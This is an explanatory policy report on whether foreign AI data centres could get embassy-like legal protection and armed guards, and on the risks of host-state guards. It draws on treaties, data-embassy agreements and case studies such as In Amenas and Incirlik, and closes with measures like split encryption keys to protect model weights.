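AI companies may have more reason to follow the separate UN talks on business and human rights. Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears* reported that the twelfth session was under way in October 2026. The proposed treaty is meant to hold transnational corporations accountable for human rights violations and give affected communities access to justice. If governments adopt it, people harmed by guards at an AI site might more easily bring a claim against the company that hired the guards.

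## Could a foreign AI site be protected like an embassy?

A foreign AI site could get some of an embassy's legal protection, but only if the host state agreed to it in a treaty or a law. The best-known precedent, a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, bars Luxembourg's officials from Estonia's server room but has no clause on armed Estonian guards. Agreements on visiting troops allow armed foreign guards, but they cover soldiers, not a company's staff. All of these protections are legal and can't physically stop someone who ignores them.

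### What a host state owes an embassy

An embassy's protection comes from a treaty that nearly every country has joined, the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law). It defines the "premises of the mission" as the buildings and land a diplomatic mission uses for its work, including the home of the head of mission. Ownership does not matter, so a rented floor in an office block can qualify.

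Article 22 makes these premises inviolable, so the host state's agents may not enter without the consent of the head of mission, even with a search warrant. The text has no exception for a fire. The same article gives the host state a "special duty" to take all appropriate steps to protect the premises against intrusion and damage, which its police must do from outside unless they have consent to enter.

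An embassy is on the host state's territory, although many people believe otherwise. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires people with diplomatic privileges to respect local law, including firearms law. Immunity usually protects a diplomat who breaks that law from prosecution, but it does not make the conduct legal. The Convention gives missions no general right to keep guns.

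Armed embassy guards therefore depend on the host state's consent, or at least its tolerance. Some governments issue permits, while others know about the guns and don't object as long as they stay inside the embassy. A host state that objects can refuse to let the guards in or demand that they leave. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Khartoum in September 2012, the United States wanted to send extra Marines. Sudan refused and said it could protect the embassy itself.

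### Police, local guards and Marines

Host-state police guard the street outside a typical American embassy because only they have authority there. Guards at the gates check visitors and vehicles. Most of these guards are local people who work for the State Department or its contractors, and local law largely determines whether they can have guns. At more than 150 diplomatic posts, US Marines guard the inside under the direction of a State Department security officer.

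For decades, the Marines' first task was to protect classified material, and their second was to protect staff. The United States gave higher priority to protecting staff after the Benghazi attack in 2012. A detachment may have fewer than ten Marines, so it can't hold off a large crowd for long. It can delay attackers while the staff destroy classified material and wait for the host state's police.

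An AI company could copy this layout fairly closely, with police outside, unarmed local guards at the gate and a small armed team near the machines. Getting permission for the armed team would be the hard part.

### Tehran, Benghazi and London

On 4 November 1979, several hundred militants overran the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, found that Iranian security personnel made no apparent effort to stop them. The embassy's Marine guards used tear gas but did not shoot. Steel doors delayed the militants for longer, and they took more than two hours to reach the upper floor of the main building and another hour to get into the vault. Meanwhile, the staff shredded documents and called the Iranian Foreign Ministry for help, but none came.

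The Court ruled against Iran in May 1980. It did not treat the first attack as Iran's own act, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state. But it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, because Iran knew its duties, knew that help was urgent and had the means to provide it. Iran also became responsible for the occupation once Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, endorsed it. The Court ordered Iran to release the hostages and give up the embassy. Iran ignored the order and held the last 52 hostages until January 1981, when it freed them under a deal that Algeria brokered.

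With three hours, the staff of an AI site could protect its secrets better than the embassy staff did. The militants pieced many of the shredded papers back together, but they could not have read encrypted model weights once staff had erased the only key on the site.

Dozens of armed men attacked the American mission in Benghazi, Libya, on the night of 11 September 2012. The mission had five American security agents, three members of a local militia and five unarmed guards from a private contractor, but no Marines. The attackers set buildings on fire, and Ambassador Christopher Stevens and a colleague died in the smoke. Two more Americans died in a later attack on a nearby CIA annex. A State Department review board found the mission's security "grossly inadequate" for such an attack.

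The board also noted that the United States had never formally notified Libya of the mission, so its legal status was doubtful. Proper status might have strengthened a complaint afterwards, but it would have done little to deter the attackers. Libya's new government also had few reliable forces to send a year after the civil war.

On 17 April 1984, someone inside the Libyan mission in St James's Square, London, fired a submachine gun at demonstrators and killed Yvonne Fletcher, a police officer. Police surrounded the building but did not go in, because Article 22 has no exception for murder. Britain broke off relations with Libya and let the occupants leave ten days after the shooting. Police searched the building only after it had lost its protection, and found guns and ammunition. Four decades later, no criminal court had convicted anyone of the murder.

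Parliament responded with a 1987 Act that requires a minister's consent for a building to count as diplomatic premises, and allows that consent to be withdrawn. After the St James's Square shooting, the government will be reluctant to let foreigners keep guns in another building that its police can't enter, particularly one that attracts protesters, as data centres do.

### Why a company's data centre is not a mission

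Diplomatic privileges exist for the benefit of governments. According to the Convention's preamble, in the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs copy, their purpose is to help missions do their work "as representing States". That work includes negotiating with the host government and protecting the home country's citizens. Training an AI model isn't one of the listed functions, and an AI company doesn't represent a state.

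The United States could not extend embassy protection to a data hall by renting it and declaring it part of the embassy. A mission needs the host state's consent to open offices in another town, and Article 41 forbids using mission premises for anything incompatible with the mission's functions. The embassy's own files are inviolable wherever they are, but that protection does not cover a company's model weights.

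Even governments have avoided relying on the Convention for their own servers. Estonia first had diplomats carry hard drives of important state data to its embassies, according to *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026). When it wanted a proper data centre in another country, it negotiated a treaty. Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia didn't want to be the first to test in court whether the Convention applied.

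### What Estonia got from Luxembourg

The result was the first data embassy, meaning servers abroad that a treaty or law gives protections modelled on those of an embassy. The Luxembourg parliament (Chambre des Députés) published the agreement and the government's explanation of it in *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017).

| Clause | What the governments agreed | What similar terms would mean at an AI site |
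|---|---|---|
| Premises (Articles 1 and 2) | Luxembourg provides a dedicated space and leases it to Estonia | The host state would control the building around the machines |
| Entry (Article 3) | No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, which the treaty presumes in a fire or other dangerous emergency | Police could probably follow armed attackers inside, but a host state could also invent an emergency |
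| Protection (Article 4) | Luxembourg must take all appropriate measures against intrusion or damage, to the standard of its own protection | The site would be about as safe as the host's own government sites |
| Equipment and data (Articles 5 and 6) | Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and its data count as inviolable state archives | A local court could not order the seizure of the chips or weights |
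| Law and disputes (Article 8) | International and EU law apply, supplemented by Luxembourg's law; arbitrators settle disputes between the two states | Local gun law would probably still apply, and the company could not bring a case itself |
| Ending (Article 10) | Either state may end the agreement with 24 months' notice | The company would have time to move its chips |

The agreement has no clause on guards or weapons. According to OECD OPSI, the servers are in a data centre that the Luxembourg government owns, and Estonia's Information System Authority is responsible for the data embassy's security. This probably means computer security, since the Authority also helps design the system. Any guards at the building most likely answer to Luxembourg. According to the government's explanation, the building must also meet NATO standards for physical security.

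The agreement gives no immunity to individuals, so an Estonian guard who shot someone there would face Luxembourg's criminal law like anyone else.

Some descriptions of the arrangement go much further than its text. Article 4 places the premises within Luxembourg's territory, and Article 8 applies some of Luxembourg's law, but an Estonian official told Euronews (2019), "It's our territory, our jurisdiction." Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. A Gartner analyst, however, told Allan that true data embassies give server racks the same immunity and inviolability as a physical embassy.

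Scholars disagree about how much such treaties can achieve. Mando Rachovitsa argues that well-designed law and technology can let a state exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Nighat is more sceptical, calling the idea "a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control" in Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. The bet was reasonable for Estonia, which wanted a backup in case Russia attacked and chose a host in both NATO and the EU. It would be riskier for an AI company whose host state might want the model for itself.

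### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia wants to offer similar protection to many countries at once. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), consulted the public on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025. The law had not come into force by January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). Internet Policy Review still called it a draft at the end of August.

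The draft describes three kinds of data centre, or "hub". One kind, the private hub, would be run by a foreign government under a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* notes that the agreement would set out immunities for the hub's staff as well as its premises and data, which goes further than the Estonian treaty. Saudi officials could enter only in emergencies. Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025) gives fires and "national emergencies" as examples, and "national emergencies" could cover many situations.

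None of this would permit foreign guards to carry guns. According to *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (Yates, 2025), Saudi Arabia would protect private hubs. If an agreement counted American guards as staff, their immunity might keep them out of a Saudi court after a shooting, but they would still need authority to carry guns. Saudi Arabia's ordinary rules reserve private guarding for Saudis, so the agreement would have to make an exception.

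An extended hub is closer to what an AI company would want, because an approved private operator runs it. The operator's home government would have to sign an agreement and guarantee that the operator followed the rules. Yates reports that the provisions for private hubs would also apply to extended ones unless the parties agreed otherwise. But Bird & Bird describes an extended hub as holding data for a foreign government, so a cluster that trains a commercial model may not qualify.

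A virtual hub would need no treaty. A local provider would run it, and the law of the customer's home country would govern what the customer stored there. An American company's weights could therefore come under American courts while the building stayed under ordinary Saudi law. That might help in a dispute over a demand for data, but it wouldn't affect who guarded the site.

The Saudi cabinet could end any of these arrangements to protect national security, or if the two countries broke off relations. At a virtual hub, the protections would normally last for 120 days after termination. For the other two arrangements, Yates says the bilateral agreement would set the period, though Pinsent Masons describes the 120 days as a general minimum. It would be much safer to ask for two years, as in Luxembourg, because although a model can be copied in hours, moving a large cluster and finding power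 for it elsewhere can take years.

Data embassy laws also do not protect data centres from air attack. Bahrain passed one in 2018, and an Iranian drone damaged an Amazon data centre there in March 2026.

### How visiting troops guard their bases

Status-of-forces agreements, which set the legal position of one country's troops in another, cover the questions about guns that the Estonian treaty leaves out. Under the NATO agreement of 1951, soldiers may carry arms if their orders authorise it. Units may police the bases they occupy by agreement with the host state, but their military police need a further arrangement to work outside those bases. If a soldier shoots someone in the course of his official duties, his own country has the first right to try him.

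A separate 1960 agreement lets American forces take the measures they need to safeguard their bases in Japan. Because the two governments agreed to this, armed Americans can guard sites there, even though private guards on land may not carry guns.

These agreements generally don't cover a private company's guards. To use one for an AI site, the United States would have to post soldiers there or put the computers on an existing base. The host state would probably have to approve either plan, since it agreed to host troops for defence, not commercial computing. Soldiers would also make the site a more obvious target in a war.

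Governments have sometimes extended diplomatic status to technical sites. In the 1990s, Britain agreed to treat American staff at RAF Croughton, a US communications station in Northamptonshire, as embassy staff. The United States waived the staff's immunity from British criminal courts for acts outside their duties, but the waiver didn't cover their families. In August 2019, a staff member's wife drove on the wrong side of the road near the base, killed a 19-year-old motorcyclist, Harry Dunn, and then left the country. The two governments extended the waiver to families the following year. Croughton is a useful precedent for an AI site, but it is also the first case a host state's negotiators would raise against granting one diplomatic status.

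### What an agreement on armed guards would have to settle

Suppose the United States and a host state want a few armed Americans inside an AI data centre. Their agreement would need to cover at least these points:

- Who the guards are. A host state would probably accept another government's employees more readily than a company's contractors. The agreement should limit their number and let the host state reject individuals.
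- Authority to carry. The agreement should exempt the guards from named firearms laws, list their weapons and mark on a map where they may carry them. In many countries, parliament would have to pass a law as well.
- Authority to use force. The guards need written rules that allow lethal force only to protect life. A European host state would remain bound by Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so it couldn't agree that shootings would go unpunished.
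- Trials. The two governments should decide in advance who investigates a shooting and which country's courts try the guard.
- Entry. The agreement should define an emergency, say who declares one, and let police and firefighters in quickly under escort.
- The outer fence. The host state should promise a response time and practise with the guards inside, because a handful of people can only delay a serious attack.
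- The end of the agreement. The guards should be able to stay, with their weapons, until the company has removed its chips and erased its data.

The company could settle some of these points by contract, such as response times. Only governments can grant the exemptions from gun law and the rules on trials, so the company would need its home government to negotiate for it. The United States has some leverage because it controls exports of advanced chips. In May 2025, Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders expected the Saudi draft law to help the kingdom obtain restricted chips. Washington could ask for armed guards as part of a chip deal.

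### Why a host state might refuse

The best argument for refusing comes from Iraq. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, who were escorting US diplomats, opened fire in Baghdad's Nisour Square. Iraqi investigators counted 17 dead civilians. An occupation-era order shielded the guards from Iraqi courts, and Iraq insisted on jurisdiction over American contractors in its next agreement with Washington. American courts eventually convicted four of the guards, but President Trump pardoned them in 2020. A host state could reasonably give little weight to a promise to try guards in American courts.

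The host state would also worry about what it couldn't see inside. The same concern came up at the 1961 conference that negotiated the Vienna Convention. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* describes the use of radio transmitters as probably the most controversial issue there, because host states feared that embassies would broadcast propaganda from buildings the host couldn't control. The final text lets a mission install a transmitter only with the host state's consent. An AI cluster can do far more than a transmitter, including helping with cyberattacks on the host state, so a government might insist on some right to inspect the site before it allowed guns there.

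A country that lets American guards carry guns at an American data centre sets a precedent, which will make it harder to refuse China the same terms or to explain to its own companies why their guards must be unarmed. The Gulf states already have their own protective forces, and a government that provides the guards also gains influence over the tenant.

A host state is most likely to accept a small foreign presence, such as a few armed employees of the tenant's home government who never leave the machine hall, while the host's own forces guard everywhere else. Many governments already tolerate something close to this at American embassies. The home government would also have to want the arrangement and pay for guards it might prefer to post at an embassy.

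## What can go wrong when host-state forces guard foreign AI compute?

Host-state forces can spy on the site they guard, arrive too late to save it, give their government leverage over the tenant, or take the site over. They can also hurt people and leave the company facing a lawsuit. Private guards would help with some of these problems but can't stop a government that wants to take the site. A company can usually protect itself better by arranging the site so that even a disloyal guard gets little of value.

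### Four risks of building abroad

Brookings separates the risks of overseas AI sites into theft, jurisdiction, dependency and physical vulnerability. Under theft, it includes sabotage and secret access to AI systems, which guards can either assist or prevent. Jurisdiction is the risk that the host state's law will force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. A court can order this without involving the guards, and even close allies have such powers.

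Relying on compute abroad gives the host state leverage, because moving a large cluster is slow and expensive. Brookings compares this dependence, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and warns that the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend computers abroad. The clusters are also vulnerable to physical attacks, such as the 2026 drone strikes in the Gulf.

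The distinction is useful because a remedy for one risk may do nothing about another. Encryption makes stolen weights unreadable but doesn't prevent a power cut. A treaty can settle which country's courts have authority over the data, but Brookings points out that no agreement with the host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety. Brookings doesn't estimate how likely these risks are or conclude that they rule out building abroad.

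### Guards who spy or help thieves

The damage a corrupt guard can do depends mostly on which areas he can enter. A gendarme at the outer gate can note when engineers change shifts, photograph their badges or let a van in unchecked. This would help someone plan a theft, but it wouldn't give the gendarme access to the model weights. A guard who patrols the data halls alone at night could attach a device to a server or steal a drive.

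There doesn't seem to be a public case of police or soldiers stealing data from an AI site they were guarding. The best evidence on inside help comes from a gas plant near In Amenas, Algeria, which militants seized in January 2013. Energy Voice reported a British coroner's findings that the attackers seemed to have plans of the site and inside information, and that witnesses saw them with lists of names. According to Algeria's prime minister, a former driver at the plant had helped the attackers and joined the attack.

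The driver was not a guard, but the plant's civilian guards were careless. They let some Algerian workers in without searching them and didn't always log staff movements. *Death in the desert* (Gatton and Olden, 2013) reports that a month before the attack, two armed men in gendarme uniforms were reportedly seen in the main gas plant, where guns were forbidden because of the risk of explosion. Paul Morgan, who handled security liaison for the site, demanded to know why nobody had told him.

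Keenan (2016), in *Report on In Amenas*, alleges that Algeria's intelligence service organised the attack as a false-flag operation that went wrong. This remains an allegation, and Ard (2023), in *Intelligence warning in the corporate sector*, treats the service's links with militants as a matter of rumour and controversy. Even if the allegation is false, a company may still face a host state whose army, police and intelligence service want different things.

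Private guards would be somewhat safer, because the company could choose them and dismiss anyone it distrusted without asking a ministry. But Saudi Arabia requires private guards to be citizens, and many other countries prefer citizens. An intelligence service can threaten a local guard's licence or family almost as easily as it can give a gendarme an order.

### Guards who arrive too late

The In Amenas plant belonged to a joint venture of BP, Norway's Statoil and Algeria's state energy company, Sonatrach. Ard describes three layers of guards. Soldiers based 45 kilometres away watched a wide area of desert, gendarmes ran the patrols, checkpoints and escorts near the plant, and unarmed civilians stood at the gates.

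At 5.47 a.m. on 16 January, gunmen fired on a bus taking staff to the airport. Within a few minutes, according to the coroner, attackers had broken into both the living quarters and the gas-processing area. UPI (2013) reports that Statoil's investigators said the attackers seized the whole facility in 15 minutes. Soldiers from the garrison arrived by 6.55. If the 15 minutes began with the first shots, the soldiers arrived about 53 minutes after the facility had been seized.

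Keenan writes that the gendarmes defended the bus for at least 45 minutes, and that the attackers killed or captured nobody on board. But the plant had about 800 workers on two compounds three kilometres apart. The Guardian's *In Amenas murders* (2015) reports that there were no armed guards at the gates of the living quarters or in the site's 12 watchtowers. The gendarmes also had to borrow jeeps and drivers from the company for their patrols.

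The site's barriers couldn't make up for this. Energy Voice reports that the site lacked reinforced steel gates and speed bumps. The joint venture had started adding double fences, vehicle barriers, cameras and alarms in 2009, but Ard says it never finished the work. Under the rule nuclear planners use, the site needed either barriers that could hold for more than an hour after the first alarm or armed responders much closer.

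Statoil's *Publication of the investigation report on the In Amenas terrorist attack* (2013) concludes that neither Statoil nor the joint venture could have prevented the attack, but questions how much they relied on the Algerian military. Neither had imagined a large armed force reaching the plant. The investigators interviewed 136 people, which makes their findings more useful than most accounts of the attack. But Ard criticises the full report for avoiding the army's performance because Statoil still had a commercial arrangement with the Algerian government.

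AI companies will be just as reluctant to write down that their host's soldiers are slow or badly led. Ard adds that a written warning can create legal trouble for the company if it turns out to be right. A sensible company would ask an outside expert for a frank assessment before signing an agreement.

The coroner found that the joint venture had also combined the chance of a terrorist attack with the lesser risk of damage to a pipeline, and the resulting score was too low to cause alarm. An AI company could make the same mistake by averaging the risk of an armed raid with that of a broken lock.

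A few armed private guards at the inner gates might have gained some time, but 32 heavily armed attackers would probably have beaten them. Better gates look like the cheaper improvement. One guard helped greatly without a gun by setting off the alarm. Many workers hid when they heard it, and Ard says the attackers struggled to find them.

Guards can also leave before an attack, since the authorities in Britain and India may move armed officers elsewhere. A contract with a private firm can include a notice period and penalties, so private guards protect better against an orderly withdrawal. Private guards are probably worse in a war, because civilians can resign.

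### Protection as leverage

A government can use guards against a tenant without sending them into the building. The guards could spend hours searching each lorry, take weeks to approve an engineer's pass, or cut patrols just after a threat to the site. Any of these might have an innocent explanation, so the tenant would struggle to prove that the government was punishing it.

Private guards would let the company control its own gate, but they would help little in a serious dispute with the host state, which would still control the roads, visas, customs and usually the electricity.

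Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, shows what can happen to a foreign tenant that depends on the host for power. In July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. According to Inside Defense, the base had 2,700 American personnel and was "widely believed" to hold tactical nuclear weapons. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) reports that a Turkish aircraft took off from Incirlik to refuel the jets that bombed parliament. The base's Turkish commander asked the Americans for asylum, but they refused, and he was later arrested.

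POWER (2016) reports that the Turkish government cut the electricity. It also closed the airspace to military aircraft. The government was probably trying to stop the plotters from flying, so this isn't good evidence that it wanted to put pressure on the United States. But the control tower lost power while American aircraft were over Syria and Iraq, so the conflict between the government and the plotters still harmed the Americans.

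The base used backup generators to keep aircraft flying, and a military spokesman called the effect on operations "exceedingly minimal". Power returned on 22 July after about six days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*, although Rumbaugh (2016), in the Air Force article *39th CS keeps comm channels open*, calls it an eight-day outage. In Business Insider's *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'*, a Pentagon spokesman admitted that a long outage might have forced the military to make adjustments.

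An AI cluster would find six days much harder. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site running at full load would need:

100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 0.25 litres = 600,000 litres a day.

That is 20 tankers carrying 30,000 litres each. A one-gigawatt site would need 200 tankers a day, and the guards at the gate could turn them back. Few operators would try to keep training a model under those conditions. Most would need only enough backup power to save their work and shut down safely, which is much easier to provide.

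Incirlik also shows that a host state can split into opposing sides. A company may have an agreement with the defence ministry, but the officer in charge of its gate may join a rebellion against the minister. Private guards might have less reason to take sides, but they couldn't hold the gate against either side's troops.

### A host state that takes the site

Nobody seized the US assets at Incirlik. Fighter Sweep quotes an American military spokesman who said that US assets in Turkey were under control and that nobody had tried to challenge that control. The Americans also had their own troops inside the base, which a company wouldn't have.

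An AI company should fear something like the army's raids on data centres during Myanmar's 2021 coup. Guards who seize a site can reach everything in it, because they have the time and weapons to force every door. A government could also seize the site quietly by issuing an emergency decree and ordering the guards already at the gate to keep the tenant out.

Private guards could do almost nothing to stop the host state from entering a site. The state can cancel their licences or arrest them, and any who fired on police enforcing an official order would probably be committing a serious crime. A company shouldn't ask them to resist. A treaty that made the premises inviolable would make entry unlawful but wouldn't physically prevent it.

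If the host government seized the data center, it would get the building, the power equipment and the chips. It could probably use many of the chips, though it would lose the manufacturer's support and might find it hard to buy more. It would get usable model weights only if the company had left an unencrypted copy there, or an encrypted copy and its keys. The company can therefore do far more to protect the weights than to protect the chips.

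### Excessive force and lawsuits

Guards can also cause harm well outside the data hall. They may shoot a protester, beat a local resident or fire on the people they came to rescue. At In Amenas, the Algerian army refused to negotiate and attacked a convoy in which the militants were moving hostages. Army bullets killed some of the hostages, including Carlos Estrada Valencia, a BP vice-president.

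The best-known lawsuit over soldiers guarding a company's site concerns ExxonMobil's gas operations in Aceh, an Indonesian province then in conflict. Eleven villagers sued in the United States in 2001, alleging that Indonesian soldiers the company had contracted as guards had tortured, abused and killed people around 2000.

In 2019 the judge dismissed their claims under the Alien Tort Statute, according to Justia's *John Doe I, et al v. Exxon Mobil Corp, et al* (2019). That statute lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law. The case continued over whether the company had been negligent. ExxonMobil argued that it had too little connection with what the soldiers had done, but the judge largely rejected that argument in 2022, as Kitco (2023) reported.

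According to the villagers' lawyers, the judge in the 2022 ruling found that eyewitness testimony and the company's internal documents were enough for a reasonable jury to find that the guards had committed abuses (Cohen Milstein, *After 20 Years of Litigation, Victims' Stories of Abuses by Security Forces*, 2022). Their account favours their clients, but it shows that a company's own records may become evidence against it.

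The two sides settled in May 2023, just before the trial, and kept the terms confidential. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Settles Indonesia Human Rights Suit on Eve of Trial* (2023) dates the filing to 15 May. The Aceh case shows that a claim against a company over what its host's soldiers did can reach the eve of trial, and that defending it can take 22 years. It doesn't establish that a company must pay for what those soldiers do, because no jury decided whether ExxonMobil was liable.

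A company can also face claims for providing too little protection. Energy Voice reported that the families of two BP employees killed at In Amenas sued BP in the High Court in London, alleging that it failed to take reasonable steps to protect the employees. An AI company that sent away a brutal police unit without replacing it could face a similar claim.

A company guarded by soldiers may have to rely on persuasion, as the Voluntary Principles recommend. If it employs its own guards, it has more control over the use of force but also more liability, as in South Africa. Most AI companies still seem better off with their own guards, because preventing a shooting matters more than having a legal defence after one.

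### Why a company might still want state forces

In Amenas shows why companies accept state protection, even though it is often told as a story of military failure. The gendarmes saved everyone on the bus. Special forces with helicopters eventually retook the plant, with terrible loss of life, and no private firm could have done it. Fox News' *Norwegian report questions military security at Algeria gas facility* quotes the chief investigator, Torgeir Hagen, as saying that no force, military or otherwise, can guarantee total protection.

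Algeria's forces also had a good record before 2013. They had protected the country's oil and gas sites through a civil war, and Ard counts only 11 attacks on such sites between 2005 and 2011, none of them in a remote area. In 2016, when militants attacked another BP and Statoil plant at In Salah, the army reacted quickly and reportedly killed four of them, according to *Algeria*, an analysis in the UN refugee agency's web archive. That attack was much smaller, so it doesn't prove that the army would have stopped another one on the scale of In Amenas.

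State forces can often arrest and search people when private guards can't. They can also get intelligence on an attack before it starts, and call on aircraft, armoured vehicles and thousands of reinforcements. A private guard facing three trucks of gunmen can do little except call state forces for help.

A company may have no choice but to rely on host-state forces. A year after the In Amenas attack, Algeria still refused to let BP and Statoil hire their own security at the plant. According to IBTimes UK, the two companies and Sonatrach improved the site's perimeter security, stopped combining different risks into one score, and began to work more closely with Algerian soldiers and gendarmes.

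The arguments for using state forces are strongest at the outer fence and weak inside the data halls. Soldiers can stop a truck at the gate, and the state can provide intelligence about militants, without access to the server room.

### Making the guards matter less

The simplest measure is to keep guards out of the data halls. Their posts, lockers and armoury can be outside the building, and their badges shouldn't open its inner doors. They will need a way in for emergencies, such as a sealed key that sets off an alarm when someone takes it. After they use it, staff should check every machine the guards could have touched.

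The company's own vetted staff can do the work inside. Lawfare recommends that regulators set standards for access to sensitive sites, staff screening and checks on hardware entering the building. A tenant at a foreign site can write these standards into its lease. The lease should also settle who issues passes, because vetted engineers can't do the work if the host state won't let them in.

Staff can still be threatened, so nobody at the site should be able to unlock the weights alone. The company can store the weights in encrypted form and divide the key among several places. A common method treats the key as the point where a straight line crosses an axis. Any two points on the line are enough to draw it, but infinitely many lines pass through one point, so one point reveals nothing about the key. (Real systems do this with a special kind of arithmetic.)

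Suppose the company gives one point to the site, one to its headquarters and one to a secure vault in another country. Any two can recover the key, so losing one doesn't destroy the model. Soldiers who held the site's staff at gunpoint, as in Myanmar, would get only one point, and headquarters could refuse to supply another. The company should tell the host state about the arrangement in advance, because a court or an officer might otherwise punish local staff for withholding a key they don't have.

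Split keys protect a stored model, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Encryption in use, or confidential computing, is meant to protect the weights while the computer is using them. The processor keeps data encrypted in the memory around it and decrypts them only inside a protected area. Before headquarters releases a key, the machine sends a signed report to show that its chip is genuine and is running approved software. If someone has changed the software, the report won't match the approved version and headquarters can withhold the key.

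In a tamper-response system, sensors detect when someone removes a machine's cover or drills into its case, and the machine erases its keys. This takes a moment, whereas wiping terabytes of weights could take hours. False alarms will happen, and a saboteur might trigger the sensors on purpose to stop the cluster, so the company needs a backup elsewhere and a safe way to send new keys.

| Measure | Problems it reduces | Problems it leaves |
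|---|---|---|
| Guards kept outside the building | Spying or theft by one guard | Forced entry; slow response |
| Vetted company staff inside | Secret tampering | Threats against the staff; refusal of passes |
| Split keys | Theft of stored weights; seizure | Weights already unlocked on running machines |
| Encryption in use | Spying through software or by the building's operator | Some physical attacks on the hardware |
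| Tamper response | Opening or removing machines | False alarms; deliberate interruption |
| Most sensitive weights kept at home | Theft or seizure of those weights | Loss of the chips and of service abroad |

None of these measures stops a guard from shooting someone or a government from cutting off the power. The company still needs rules on the use of force and a plan in case it loses the site.

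### How far can a company trust encrypted computing?

In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on the encryption that protects data while it is being processed. They showed that someone who can tamper with a server may be able to use fairly cheap equipment to read protected data or defeat the checks meant to prove the machine is trustworthy. The attacks affected widely used processors, whose manufacturers generally answered that they hadn't designed these protections to resist an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

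That answer describes the product fairly, but the limit is serious for an AI company abroad, where physical access is the main worry. The attacks take skill and time at the machine, so a gendarme at the outer gate is unlikely to carry one out. A technician whom a guard lets in at night is a more realistic danger. So is a government that has seized the building and can bring in its best engineers, provided the machines are still running or the government can trick headquarters into releasing a key.

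Encryption in use is still worth having because it makes theft harder and protects against many software attacks, but it doesn't make it safe to let guards into the data halls. If headquarters loses contact with the site or sees signs of a seizure, it should assume the encryption may fail and immediately stop sending keys.

### Keeping the best models at home

The safest way to protect a model's weights is not to send them abroad. Brookings asks which work belongs in which countries and under what conditions, a more useful question than whether to build abroad at all. A company could run an older or smaller model at a foreign site to answer users' questions, and keep its most capable unreleased model at home. If a guard stole the model at the foreign site, the company would lose money but keep its lead.

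The United States could make this sort of division a condition of future chip exports. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* argues that the Gulf deals need more formal governance and oversight, and rules on which models may run where would be one way to provide it. Host states might object, since many want AI campuses partly for access to the best models.

The division also has drawbacks for the company. Users far from the company's home country may get slower answers from its best model, and the foreign site earns less if it can run only older models. The division is hardest to apply to training, because a cluster has to hold the current weights while it trains a model. Moving the weights home afterwards won't help if someone copied them during the months of training. A company that trains its best model abroad therefore has to rely on all the other measures.
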